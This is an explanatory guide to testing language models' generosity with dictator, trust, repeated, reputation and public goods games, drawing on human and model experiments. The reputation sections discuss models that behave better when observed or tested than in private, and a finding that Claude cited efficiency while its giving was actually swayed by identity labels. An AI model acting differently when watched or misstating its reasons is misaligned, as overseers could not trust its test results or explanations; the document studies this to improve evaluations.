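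But distress is not quite the same as need. In one of the more distressed messages, the other model had been stuck for hours and felt it was failing. Claude may have responded to the lack of progress or to the emotional language. The tester can separate these two explanations in a dictator game by describing the same 30-point shortfall once neutrally and once with an expression of distress.

In another experiment, Claude monitored conversations and could intervene when one model was abusing another. According to the prompt, intervening would leave some number of other conversations unreviewed, which varied from zero to 200. In the three of six test conversations where this number made a difference, Claude always intervened when it was below three and did so less often as it rose. Because intervening took away from Claude's other monitoring work, the experiment shows more about how Claude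 balanced two duties than about what it would sacrifice.

In a dictator game, the multipliers from the previous section can vary how much the dictator must give up to meet the recipient's need. Covering a 30-point shortfall takes 15 points if the recipient gets two points for every point given, and 60 if the recipient gets only half a point. A model that covers the shortfall when it takes 15 points but not when it takes 60 is weighing the recipient's need against its own loss.

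### How the test can go wrong

The prompt may signal the answer the tester expects. A story about a desperate stranger, followed by a question about how much to give, reads like a request for generosity. People respond to such hints too. In another experiment by Brañas-Garza, which Lehtinen describes, dictators gave significantly more when the instructions ended with "Note that he relies on you", although this sentence gives no information about the recipient's income.

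Lukk measured a similar effect in models by adding a few words to the instructions for part of the benchmark. Under the usual wording, the median gap between external and self-caused hardship was $165. It rose to $280 when the prompt asked who would benefit most from the money, and to $381 when it asked who was most deserving. The order of the models was more stable than the size of the gaps, so a tester can trust a ranking of models more than the size of any one model's need effect.

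Cassel and colleagues also found that models asked to design experiments on other models took more steps to protect those models when the user described the work as AI welfare research. To give fewer such hints about a test's purpose, the tester can place the recipient's need among other ordinary facts, avoid words like "help" or "deserve" when asking the model to divide the money, and run each version in a new conversation so the model can't see that only the need changes.

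The other common error is to change the recipient's identity along with their need. If the recipient is "another player" in the plain game and "a single mother on a low income" in the need version, the need version also specifies the recipient's gender and family situation. Those details, rather than the low income, might explain any difference in how much the model gives.

Labels alone can have a large effect on giving. In one of the settings used by Cassel and colleagues, Claude gave resources to a GPT-5.5 model labelled as Claude Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but to a Claude Opus 4.8 model labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. The actual model behind the label had no significant effect. When Claude shared with a peer labelled as Claude, it usually cited efficiency as its reason, so asking a model for its reasons may not reveal that identity influenced it.

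Names had smaller effects in FairFund-Bench, but the size of those effects depended on the design of the prompt. The average gap between white and non-white claimants was $36 when the requests were otherwise identical, and $121 when they also described different situations. Lukk rotated the names so that every group appeared equally often with every cause of hardship. A tester can do the same on a smaller scale by presenting each of several recipients, such as a student, a retired teacher and a parent of two, both with and without the shortfall.

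## Repeating the game

Repeating the dictator game with the same recipient gives a selfish player a reason to share only if the recipient also gets to act. A recipient who never makes a decision can't respond to what the player gives, however many rounds they play. A prompt that only adds "you will play ten rounds with this person" therefore doesn't test direct reciprocity.

### Who gets to act

In the simplest repeated design, the same player is the dictator in every round and the recipient stays passive. This design shows whether giving changes with practice or with the number of meetings. If a model gives more here than in the single-round game, the expectation of repayment can't be the reason unless the model has misunderstood the rules.

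In an alternating game, the players take turns as dictator, so a player who receives a gift can reciprocate in the next round. A player may therefore give in order to receive later, or because the partner was generous before.

A tester can also let the recipient respond within each round. In the trust game, the recipient gets triple what was sent and decides how much to send back. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates, which helps the other, or defects, which earns the defector more whatever the other does. These games show how a player adjusts to a partner's conduct, but the amount sent depends partly on what the sender expects back, as well as on generosity.

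The repetition effect is best calculated from the gift in the first round, before the model has any history to react to. The alternating game needs its own control, because it changes more than the prospect of a gift in return. If each player receives 100 points on their own turn, and both have the same number of turns, they end up equal even if neither gives anything. A model that chooses equal outcomes could therefore give 50 in the plain game and nothing in the alternating one, a repetition effect of −50, without having become more selfish.

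In a suitable control, the recipient still receives 100 points later but divides them with a third person instead of the first giver. If nobody else sees the record of past gifts, the difference in giving between this version and the ordinary alternating game isolates the effect of possible repayment.

### When helping pays

Suppose that two players take turns, and that the active player can pay *c* to give the other player *b*. After each turn, there is a probability *δ* of another. Both players help until one refuses, and then neither helps again. A player who helps pays *c* now, may receive *b* on the next turn, may pay *c* again on the turn after that, and so on. The expected total is

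−*c* + *δb* − *δ*²*c* + *δ*³*b* − … = (*δb* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*²)

A player who refuses pays nothing and receives nothing more. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when

*δ* ≥ *c*/*b*

If a player gives up 10 points to give the partner 30, the chance of another turn must be at least one in three for the player to break even on average. The player can expect to gain 12.5 points over the rest of the game if that chance is 60%, and to lose about 4 if it is 20%.

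The threshold is the same if the partner responds to a refusal by refusing only once, because skipping one favour saves *c* and loses an expected *δb*. It also applies to a prisoner's dilemma with the same costs and benefits. Ghidoni and Suetens note in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* that when the game has no fixed end, the conditions for cooperation are the same whether players move in turn or simultaneously.

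In a plain transfer, the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, so *b* = *c* and the threshold is 1. A selfish player in an alternating dictator game with plain transfers therefore has no reason to share if there is any chance that the game will end. Even if another turn were certain, the players would only be passing the same 10 points back and forth. To test direct reciprocity, the tester should multiply each gift by a factor *m*, which lowers the threshold to 1/*m*.

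This calculation assumes that a point is always worth the same to both players. If the partner urgently needs 30 points for a bill, they may gain more from a plain transfer than the giver loses, so it is better not to add need and repetition at the same time.

The condition also depends on what the partner does. A selfish player has no reason to help a partner who always helps or one who never does, since helping doesn't change what either partner does. The prompt should therefore state how the partner responds, or the tester should run enough rounds for the model to find out.

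Varying the cost can reveal whether a model is simply following a rule to help. In *Favor Exchange with Private Costs* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2024), each favour has a fixed benefit but a low or high cost, and only the low-cost favours increase the players' combined earnings. In the example above, a tester could sometimes raise the cost from 10 to 40. A model that still paid 40 to give its partner 30 would reduce the total each time, and two players who both did this would be worse off than two who never helped.

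### The last round

When both players know which round is the last, a selfish player has no reason to help in that round, because the partner can't return the favour. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to help in the second-to-last round either, since helping then can't affect what happens in the last. The same argument applies to every earlier round. Economists call this backward induction.

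The table shows what players with different motives would do when help costs 10 and gives the partner 30, assuming the partner stops helping after a refusal.

| Player's motive | 20% chance of another turn | 60% chance of another turn | Known last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn as many points as possible | Refuse | Help | Refuse |
| Benefit the partner, if 30 points for them is worth 10 of one's own | Help | Help | Help |
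| Return past favours | Help if the partner helped last time | Help if the partner helped last time | Help if the partner helped last time |

If a model helps its partner until the round it knows is the last and then stops, the change suggests that the earlier help was strategic. Helping would still take the same amount from the model and give the same amount to the partner. Only the prospect of repayment has disappeared, so concern for the partner can't easily explain the change.

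Some of the decline might still come from the number of rounds already played. To check this, the tester can compare the tenth round of a ten-round game with the tenth round of a game that may continue, keeping the earlier moves the same. A drop in only the ten-round game would suggest that the model's earlier giving was strategic.

A result with no drop is harder to interpret. A model that applied backward induction perfectly would refuse to help from the start, so its helping could not drop later. A model that helped throughout might care about its partner, might have lost count of the rounds, or might be copying its earlier answers.

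Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and instrumental reciprocity*, designed an experiment to separate three motives for generosity: altruism, returning past kindness and seeking future repayment. Participants played a game with no fixed end, in which they could accept a loss to benefit their partner. Their sacrifices were broadly consistent with how selfish players would act if they expected a return, although past kindness also had a subtler influence. Generosity in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence of concern for the partner, even among people.

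### What people do when the game repeats

People generally become less generous when they play the dictator game again. Engel's meta-analysis found lower offers and fewer equal splits in repeated games. *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* (Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann, 2017) found a particularly steep decline among students who played the same games in three laboratory sessions, four weeks apart. The analysis covered the 35 dictators who attended every session.

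In four of the games, the dictator and recipient each started with 500 laboratory cents, and the dictator could take any amount of the recipient's money. How much the dictator gained for each cent taken varied between games. On average, dictators took 302 cents in the first wave, 425 in the second and 496 in the third, which left recipients with fewer than 4 cents.

The dictators faced new recipients in each wave, received no feedback about others' decisions and were anonymous even to the experimenters. The decline therefore can't easily be a reaction to how a partner had behaved. Brosig-Koch and colleagues suggest that participants may at first try to do what they think the experimenter expects, and then learn that nobody rewards or punishes their choices. Another possibility is moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel freer to behave selfishly afterwards.

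The same dictators also played four games in which they could only give. They gave about 9 cents on average in the first wave and about 6 in the later ones. Because the players started out equal, any gift left the dictator with less than the recipient, so either selfishness or inequality aversion could explain the low amounts. Researchers using only these games would have missed nearly all of the decline.

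Giving fell less in other repeated experiments. In *Second-to-Fourth Digit Ratio Has a Non-Monotonic Impact on Altruism*, students gave 32.4% of €5 in October 2010 and 17.8% in May 2011. They may have got to know each other in the meantime, and some did not take part both times. Among those who took part both times, the correlation between the two gifts was only 0.33, so a student's first gift predicted the second poorly. *The Effect of Sense of Community Responsibility on Residents' Altruistic Behavior* reports average offers of 6.01, 5.15 and 4.23 over three trials.

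Giving doesn't always decline when the game is repeated. Brosig-Koch and colleagues describe an experiment in which gifts fell over 12 rounds. In a similar experiment about a year later, gifts started low and stayed low. In another experiment, with 16 differently worded games, giving showed no overall trend.

Recipients who get a turn as dictator respond to how they were treated. In *Reciprocity in a Two-Part Dictator Game* (Ben-Ner, Kong and colleagues, 2004), recipients in one dictator game became dictators in a second. When they were dividing money with the same person, the amount they gave back was strongly correlated with the amount they had received. They knew there would be no further rounds, so they couldn't have been hoping for another gift in return.

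The correlation was weaker when the new dictator was dividing money with a third person, which suggests that part of the response was directed at the original giver. However, in *Experimental comparison of direct, general, and indirect reciprocity*, Herne, Lappalainen and Kestilä-Kekkonen (2013) found that people passed generosity on to someone else as strongly as they returned it, and that the first giver's intentions made no difference. A tester who sees a model return a generous gift should therefore check whether it would have given a stranger just as much.

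People can also cooperate by taking turns at a costly task. *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Kloosterman and Mago, 2023) studied a game in which one player had to volunteer for both to benefit. Turn-taking was the most common pattern when volunteering cost both players the same. *Taking turns* (Leo, 2017) studied pairs who could swap turns when the task was more costly for one of them, and found this surprisingly efficient even compared with what monetary payments could achieve. These aren't dictator games, but they show why a player might reasonably refuse on a particular turn. If a model refuses a demanding favour and offers an easier one later, counting refusals alone would understate its cooperation.

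### What models have done

Early language models could be unforgiving in repeated games. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. After each round, they added both players' choices and scores to the prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after that one defection.

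Changing the order or labels of the options didn't alter this result. But when the prompt said that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in the third round. Because the game had a known end, a selfish player would also be expected to defect in every round, so GPT-4's defection doesn't show that it wanted to punish its partner.

GPT-4 also had trouble taking turns in another game, where both players earned more by choosing the same option but each preferred a different one. It failed to coordinate with a program that alternated between the two options, although it did better when Akata and colleagues first asked it to predict the other player's choice. Low cooperation may therefore sometimes reflect a failure to use information from earlier rounds rather than indifference to the partner.

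*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard with 82 women who had played similar trust games. Both players started each round with 12 points, and the sender could transfer 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. Participants played either a single round or six rounds with the same partner. The models also played a third version, in which a die roll could end the game before the sixth round.

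People sent and returned more when they would meet again. The share they returned rose from 17% in the one-shot game to 34% in the first round of the repeated game. The models reacted less consistently. ChatGPT-4 returned a larger share in the repeated game but sent about half its points in both games. Claude sent more in the repeated game, but not when a die roll could end the game early.

The models also responded little to their partner's last move. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely changed theirs, and Claude lowered its transfer by about 2 points. Telling the models to be selfish or unselfish had a much larger effect than repeating the game.

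However, this comparison is flawed because Ou and colleagues had each model play against itself, so they didn't control the partner's moves, which varied less than people's did. They also ran five multi-round games, or 30 one-shot games, within a single request, so earlier games could have influenced later ones, even when the games were meant to be one-shot. A computer program that chose its moves at random would make a better partner, because the tester could then attribute differences in the model's response to those moves.

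Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Ou and colleagues collected their data between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would play. The weaknesses in the designs still matter for anyone repeating the experiments.

### When a model copies its earlier answers

If the chat history contains three rounds in which a model gave 30 points, the model may be more likely to give 30 in the fourth round because it fits the pattern. Steady giving could then reflect copying rather than a stable disposition.

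Copying also makes repeated answers less informative. Suppose gifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tester averages ten rounds from one conversation. If the rounds were independent, the standard error of that average would be about 3.2 points. If every pair of rounds had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be about 9.1 points, close to the 10 points for a single answer. The tester should therefore run many separate conversations and treat each one as a single observation.

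One way to detect copying is to write the history in advance. In a game with a passive recipient and a fresh 100 points each round, the tester can tell the model that it gave 40 points in each of the first three rounds. In other conversations, the history says 60. The fourth gift then helps separate several explanations:

| What the model is doing | Gift after three gifts of 40 | Gift after three gifts of 60 |
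|---|---|---|
| Copying its last answer | 40 | 60 |
| Splitting each round equally | 50 | 50 |
| Equalizing total earnings | 80 | 20 |

After three gifts of 40, the recipient has 120 points and the dictator has 180. Another 100 points brings the combined total to 400, so the recipient needs 80 more to reach half. After three gifts of 60, the recipient has 180 and needs only 20. A model that equalizes total earnings therefore gives less after larger gifts, while a model that copies the earlier gifts gives more.

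The tester can also change the endowment in the fourth round. If the history contains gifts of 30 out of 100 and the model now has 60 points, it could continue the pattern either by copying the number and giving 30 or by keeping the same percentage and giving 18.

A model may also continue a pattern because it treats its earlier gifts as a commitment. The tester can check this by attributing the same history to a previous dictator whose role the model is taking over. If the history still influences the model's gifts, commitment to its own past choices is a less likely explanation. The tester can also put the same numbers in an unrelated task, such as three estimates of an object's length, to see whether the model repeats them when they have nothing to do with giving.

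In an alternating game, the tester should vary the model's past gifts separately from the partner's. Otherwise the two will usually be correlated, since generous players tend to receive more in return. Suppose that in the history, the model gave 20 and the partner gave 40. If the model gives 40 on the next turn, this suggests that it is matching its partner's generosity, although it could just be copying the number. The tester can check by telling the model that a random draw determined the partner's gift. If the model still gives 40, it is not responding to a deliberate kindness.

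## Making the choice known to others

Researchers use the word "reputation" for at least three situations. Somebody may watch the dictator choose but have no way to respond. The experimenter may announce the choice under the dictator's name, so that others can judge the dictator. Or the choice may go on a record that future partners read before deciding how to treat the dictator. Only the record can affect how much the dictator earns, so a player who wants only money should ignore a watcher or an announcement.

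If a prompt says only that the choice "will be public", the model has to guess which situation it is in, and a larger gift could be a response to any of the possible situations.

### Adding an audience step by step

The tester can separate the three situations by mentioning the same people in every version and changing only what they learn. For example, each prompt could describe a possible observer, a group of 20 people who hear about the game, and a later player who decides whether the dictator receives a bonus of 60 points.

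| Version | What others learn | What a larger gift than in the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The group hears that the game took place, but nobody learns the amount | Nothing, since this is the baseline |
| Watched | The observer sees the amount, but doesn't know who gave it and can't tell anyone | A response to being seen |
| Announced | The group also learns the amount and the dictator's name, but never deals with the dictator | A wish to be well thought of |
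| On record | The later player also sees the amount before deciding on the bonus | An expectation of reward |

The reputation effect is the amount given in one of the last three versions minus the amount given in the private version, which serves as the plain game here. The tester should say which version the effect refers to. If a model gives 20 points in private, 22 when watched, 35 when the group learns its name and 50 when the gift goes on record, the reputation effect of the record version is 30 points. Of these, the observer adds 2, the announcement 13 and the record 15.

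The prompt should also explain how the later player decides. In the first three versions, the player could toss a coin. In the record version, the player could award the bonus whenever the dictator gave at least 30 points, and not otherwise. Giving 30 would then earn the dictator a net 30 points if the bonus is 60, but lose 10 if it is 20. A model that maximizes only its own points should give 30 in the first case and nothing in the second.

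The dictator's name can also affect its choice. A model playing under its product name might try to protect its developer's image, whereas "Player 7" has no reputation outside the game. The tester should therefore use the same name throughout.

Privacy is harder to arrange for a model than for a person, because the model's answer is text that somebody can read. The tester can make the private version truthful by having software save only the average gift across many conversations and explaining this in the prompt. The model may still treat the prompt as a test.

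### How a record can make helping pay

In indirect reciprocity, the return for a favour comes from a third party. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed how this could sustain cooperation in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and its companion paper, *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Their model works as follows:

1. Every player starts with an image score of zero.
2. The model repeatedly picks two players at random, a donor and a recipient. The donor can pay *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit, *b*.
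3. The donor looks at the recipient's score and helps if it is at least *k*, a number that differs between players.
4. Helping raises the donor's score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. The recipient's score stays the same.
5. After many such meetings, players leave offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring inherit their *k*.

In one simulation with 100 players, the strategy *k* = 0 had replaced all others after 166 generations. Players with this strategy help newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. Each player took part in 2.5 meetings per generation on average, so two players almost never met twice and direct reciprocity couldn't explain the result.

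Cooperation was less stable when offspring sometimes adopted a new strategy at random. Players who help everybody earn as much as discriminating players when there are no selfish players, so their numbers can grow by chance. Selfish players can then exploit them and spread, until discriminating players take over again.

Nowak and Sigmund also worked out how widely people must know each other's records. In this simpler version, a record shows only whether a player helped the last time they were a donor. Let *q* be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. Donors help unless they know the recipient has a bad record.

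A player who refuses to help saves *c*. When that player next needs help, the donor knows about the refusal with probability *q*, and the player then misses out on *b*. The expected loss is *qb*, so helping can pay only if *qb* > *c*, or

*q* > *c*/*b*

If help costs 10 points and gives the recipient 30, helping is worthwhile only when donors know more than a third of the records. When they know half, a donor who refuses saves 10 points but loses an average of 15 in later help. In repeated play between two partners, the same ratio sets the minimum chance of another turn. A plain transfer can't meet the condition in either case, because the recipient gains only what the donor gives up.

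The game must also last long enough that players who refuse to give are later refused help themselves. According to Nowak and Sigmund, the average number of rounds must be more than (*qb* + *c*)/(*qb* − *c*). In the example, the average must be more than 5 rounds if donors know half the records and more than 11 if they know 40%.

Information spreads less completely in large groups. When about ten bystanders saw each decision, cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50, and 18% in groups of 100.

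### Judging someone who refused to help

Image scoring treats every refusal alike. If Cathy refuses to help a man who never helps anyone, her score falls by one, just as if she had refused a generous person. The next donor may then refuse her, so withholding help from selfish people puts her at a disadvantage.

Atlas of Science's *Costly reputation maintenance behavior is a building block of human cooperation* gives an example in which Anne is deciding whether to help Bob. She needs to know whether Bob helped Cathy and whether Cathy had helped Dan, because if Cathy had refused Dan, Bob may have had a good reason to refuse her.

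The table compares four rules for judging a donor. All four count helping a partner with a good reputation as good and refusing one as bad, so they differ only when the partner has a bad reputation. The last column gives the approximate level of cooperation in simulations from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). In these simulations, a favour gives the recipient five times what the donor gives up, and everyone agrees on who has a good reputation.

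| Rule | Helping a bad partner | Refusing a bad partner | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Stern judging does best here, but it depends on observers agreeing about each person's reputation. When people form their own opinions, one observer may see a refusal as justified punishment while another sees it as unprovoked. In this case, cooperation fell almost to zero under a rule close to stern judging, while rules close to image scoring sustained more cooperation.

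Richer rules don't always produce more help among real people either. In laboratory experiments for *Three essays on indirect reciprocity*, Marietta Leina (2024) found more helping overall with image scores than with one version of the standing rule, especially when helping cost everyone the same. That version was better at directing help toward people who helped others. In a further experiment, a stricter version sustained reciprocal help best.

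Two players with strict but different rules may even refuse to share with each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a tournament in which each player publishes a written strategy instead of building up a record. A language model reads both players' strategies and works out whether the dictator would share the money equally or keep it all. One strategy, "Cooperation coalition", is to take from anyone who shares with exploiters, including people who share with everybody. Another, "Chivalry", is to take from anyone who would take from people who share with everybody, so each strategy punishes behavior that the other requires. The language models only interpreted the strategies, so the tournament doesn't show how generous they would be themselves.

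A model that refuses to help a partner with a bad record isn't necessarily selfish. The prompt should describe whom the partner refused and what those people had done. The tester can then keep the model's choice private and compare how it treats partners with good records, bad records and records of justified refusals. If the model helps everyone except partners who refused without a good reason, it is applying a standard, since a private choice can't improve its reputation.

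### What people do when others can see

*Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991 working paper, published in 1994) found that dictators gave very little when even the experimenter couldn't identify them. In each session, each of 14 dictators opened an envelope inside a large cardboard box, where nobody could see them. Twelve of the envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. The dictator kept any ten pieces and left the other ten for a recipient in another room. The other two envelopes held only blank slips, so recipients who got no money couldn't be sure that their dictator had refused to share.

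Of the 36 dictators who had money to divide, two-thirds gave nothing and only two gave half. Both gifts and equal splits were much rarer than in Forsythe and colleagues' $10 game. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that giving depends mainly on what people expect from others, rather than on a private preference for fairness.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The procedure hid the choice from the recipient as well as the experimenter, and dictators may have taken the elaborate secrecy as a sign that selfishness was acceptable. Gifts were also not significantly lower than in another of their experiments, where the experimenter could identify the dictators, but the dictators had earned their role in a quiz and acted as sellers setting a price. Bolton and colleagues found no effect of hiding the choice from the experimenter, as mentioned in the first section.

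*Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) studied what happens when an observer can't tell who is responsible for a small gift. With a known probability, a computer replaced the dictator's choice with a fixed small amount, and observers saw only the outcome. The more often the computer intervened, the more dictators chose exactly that amount, and the fewer split equally. The dictator's choice had the same consequences whenever the computer didn't replace it, which suggests that many equal splits were partly for show.

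A tester can run the same check on a model by having a computer replace the model's choice with a gift of 5 points half the time. If the model gives 50 in the ordinary version, where its choice is announced, but 5 when the recipient can't tell whether the model or the computer chose that amount, concern for the recipient probably doesn't explain the larger gift.

Haley and Fessler reported in 2005 that dictators gave more when their computer screen displayed a pair of stylized eyes, even though nobody was watching. But two meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues in 2017 found no reliable increase in either the amount people gave or the proportion who gave anything. A tester therefore has little reason to include an equivalent for models.

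The evidence that people reward a good record is stronger. *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reports an early test in which players decided whether to give money to partners whose past choices they could see. Partners who received money had, on average, more generous records than those who didn't. *Cooperation through image scoring* (Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei, 2020) repeated the experiment with six groups of ten and confirmed that people gave more to partners with more generous records.

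However, helping a generous partner also improves the donor's own record, so the donor may be building a reputation rather than rewarding generosity. Engelmann and Fischbacher separated these motives in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*. They ran five sessions with 16 people each. In each of 80 rounds, a donor could give up 6 points so that a random partner received 15. Each participant had a score that listed their last five choices as a donor. This score was public for half of the experiment, meaning that future donors could see it, and private for the other half.

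When the recipient's score was public, donors helped 74% of the time if their own score was also public and 37% of the time if it was private. When the recipient's score was private, the figures were 69% and 32%. The prospect of a good reputation therefore roughly doubled helping. Donors with private scores still helped generous recipients more often, even though doing so couldn't earn them a reputation.

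The averages hide large differences between participants. Twenty of the 80 participants never helped while their score was private but helped several times while it was public. About a fifth of all participants helped no more often when their score was public than when it was private. Participants who responded strongly to the incentive and ignored their partners' records earned 1.23 times the session average. Those who rewarded generous partners and responded little or not at all to the incentive earned 0.69 times the average.

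Engelmann and Fischbacher also found that the most profitable public score was four favours out of five. A perfect record was still profitable, but less so, because the fifth favour cost more than it earned. People with public scores helped more when their score was below four and less when it was above four. A tester can look for the same pattern by telling a model that it has helped in one, four or all of its last five turns. If the model helps less as its record improves, but only when others can see the record, it is probably managing its reputation.

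### How models judge and build reputations

Pires and colleagues prompted 21 models to judge people who had helped or refused to help someone. The 43,200 prompts varied the names, the kind of help and the recipient's reputation. Nearly all the models rated helping good recipients as good and refusing them as bad, but their judgments differed when the recipient had a bad reputation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgments were close to image scoring and Llama 3.3 70B's were close to stern judging. In most model families, the newer and larger models were closer to simple standing.

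A model that wants to look good has a reason to help a recipient with a bad record if it uses image scoring, but a reason to refuse if it uses stern judging. Two models that care equally about reputation may therefore choose differently. The safest way to measure the effect of reputation is to use a recipient with no record.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) tested whether cooperation grows when models can see each other's past behavior. Twelve copies of a model played 12 rounds, in which the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. Donors saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that player had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest players then moved on to the next generation, joined by six new ones that wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten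 generations.

Cooperation tended to rise with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fall with GPT-4o and show no clear trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash, all of which are now old models. But Claude's players already gave more in the first generation, and results differed considerably between runs of the same model. Comparing the models therefore doesn't measure the effect of reputation. Measuring it would require the same model to play with and without the records.

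Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, did make that comparison. In their donation game, no two players met more than once. In one version, only the donor and recipient knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient then wrote a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end, averaged over five runs.

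| Model | Type, as Zhu and colleagues classify it | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
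| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

The prompt told the models to maximize their own long-term payoff, so the zeros don't show that they are selfish by default. Gossip made helping a good way to follow that instruction, so the increase doesn't show that the models became kinder. Testers who want to know what a model does by default should leave such an instruction out.

When the reasoning models knew which round was the last, they mostly refused to help, even though everyone could still read gossip about their refusals. A good reputation earns nothing in the last round and so, by backward induction, nothing in the earlier rounds either. The models' cooperation in the open-ended game therefore seems to have depended on the reward for a good reputation, rather than on the audience alone.

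Some chat models kept helping in the game with a known end when gossip was possible, although models almost never helped in that game without it. They may have cared about what others would write, or failed to work out that a good reputation wouldn't benefit them. The wording of the gossip also mattered, as cooperation fell sharply for most models when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with an unexplained 0 or 1.

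### Two readings of a large reputation effect

A model that gives 20 points in private and 50 when future partners will see its choice may simply be responding to incentives. If so, it would resemble the strategic participants in Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, and it should give less if the reward for giving shrinks. Such a model might behave well in a marketplace with reliable reviews and badly in one without them.

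The other possibility is that the model behaves well whenever others can see its choices, even if nobody can reward it. This is a bigger problem for anyone relying on tests, because people look at what a model does in a test but may not see much of its ordinary work. The test score would then overstate how generous the model is when its choices appear to be private.

The announced version helps distinguish these readings, because the group can't do anything for the dictator. If a model gives 20 points in private, 20 when the group learns its name and 50 when the gift goes on record, it is probably responding to the reward. If it gives 20 in private and 50 in both other versions, having an audience seems to be enough to make it give more. Varying the bonus provides a second check, since a model that gives just as much when the bonus can't make up for the gift must have another reason to give.

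A larger gift in the announced version might also come from the wording. An announcement can suggest that the tester expects generosity, much as "Note that he relies on you" did in Brañas-Garza's experiment. The tester can check this by changing the audience to a club that admires players who keep as much as they can. A model whose giving depends on the group's approval should give less, while one that treats any announcement as a request for generosity will probably still give more.

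The size of the reputation effect can also be misleading when the tester compares a model before and after training. Suppose a model gives 20 in private and 50 on record before training, an effect of 30 points. The effect falls to 10 if private giving rises to 40, but also if giving on record drops to 30. The model has become more generous only in the first case, so the tester should report both gifts as well as the difference.

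## Contributing to a public good

The public goods game tests whether players will contribute to a shared pot when they could benefit without contributing. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players.

### How the payoffs work

Suppose that *N* players each start with *E* points, that player *i* contributes *c*ᵢ, and that all the contributions add up to *C*. If the experimenter multiplies the pot by *r*, player *i* earns

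(*E* − *c*ᵢ) + *rC*/*N*

The table applies this formula to four players who start with 100 points each, contribute all or nothing, and share a pot that the experimenter doubles.

| Contributors | Pot after doubling | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 200 | – |
| 3 | 600 | 150 | 250 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 100 |

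A player earns 50 points more by keeping the 100 points than by contributing them, whatever the others do. But if all four players keep their points, they end up with 100 each instead of the 200 they would get if everyone contributed. Economists call a player who contributes nothing and still takes a share a free rider.

The marginal per-capita return, *r*/*N*, is the amount a player gets back from each point they contribute. Here it is 0.5. A selfish player contributes nothing if this return is below 1, but the group as a whole gains from every contribution if *r* is above 1.

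A contribution increases the players' combined earnings, unlike a gift in the plain dictator game. For each point contributed, the contributor loses half a point and each of the other three players gains half a point, so the others together gain three times what the contributor loses. A player who cares about the group's total earnings might therefore keep everything in the dictator game but contribute everything to the pot.

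A player's contribution also depends on what they expect the others to contribute. For groups, Fehr and Schmidt's inequality formula applies *β* (the dislike of having more) and *α* (the dislike of having less) to the average gap between the player and each of the others. Suppose the player expects the other three to contribute *x* points each. While the player contributes less than *x*, one more point lowers their earnings by half a point and narrows each gap by one, so their satisfaction changes by *β* − 0.5. Beyond *x*, each point lowers their satisfaction by 0.5 + *α*. A player with *β* above 0.5 therefore contributes the same amount they expect from each of the others.

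The same player would give half in the plain dictator game, where the threshold is also 0.5. A model that gives 50 points as a dictator but contributes nothing to the pot may therefore have the same preferences in both games and expect the other players to contribute nothing.

### What people contribute

People typically put about half of their endowment into the pot in the first round and about 15% in the tenth, according to the reference values in Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026).

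One explanation for the decline is conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others contribute more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr tested for it in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001). Participants filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. In each group, one randomly chosen member's table then determined their actual contribution. About half the participants were conditional cooperators, and roughly a third were free riders.

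Even one free rider can start a decline in a group of conditional cooperators. Suppose one player in a group of four never contributes. The other three each contribute 60 points in the first round, and then match the average of what the other members contributed in the previous round. Each of them contributes (60 + 60 + 0)/3, or 40 points, in the second round, about 27 in the third, and about 18 in the fourth. Their contributions fall by a third each round, although nobody has become more selfish.

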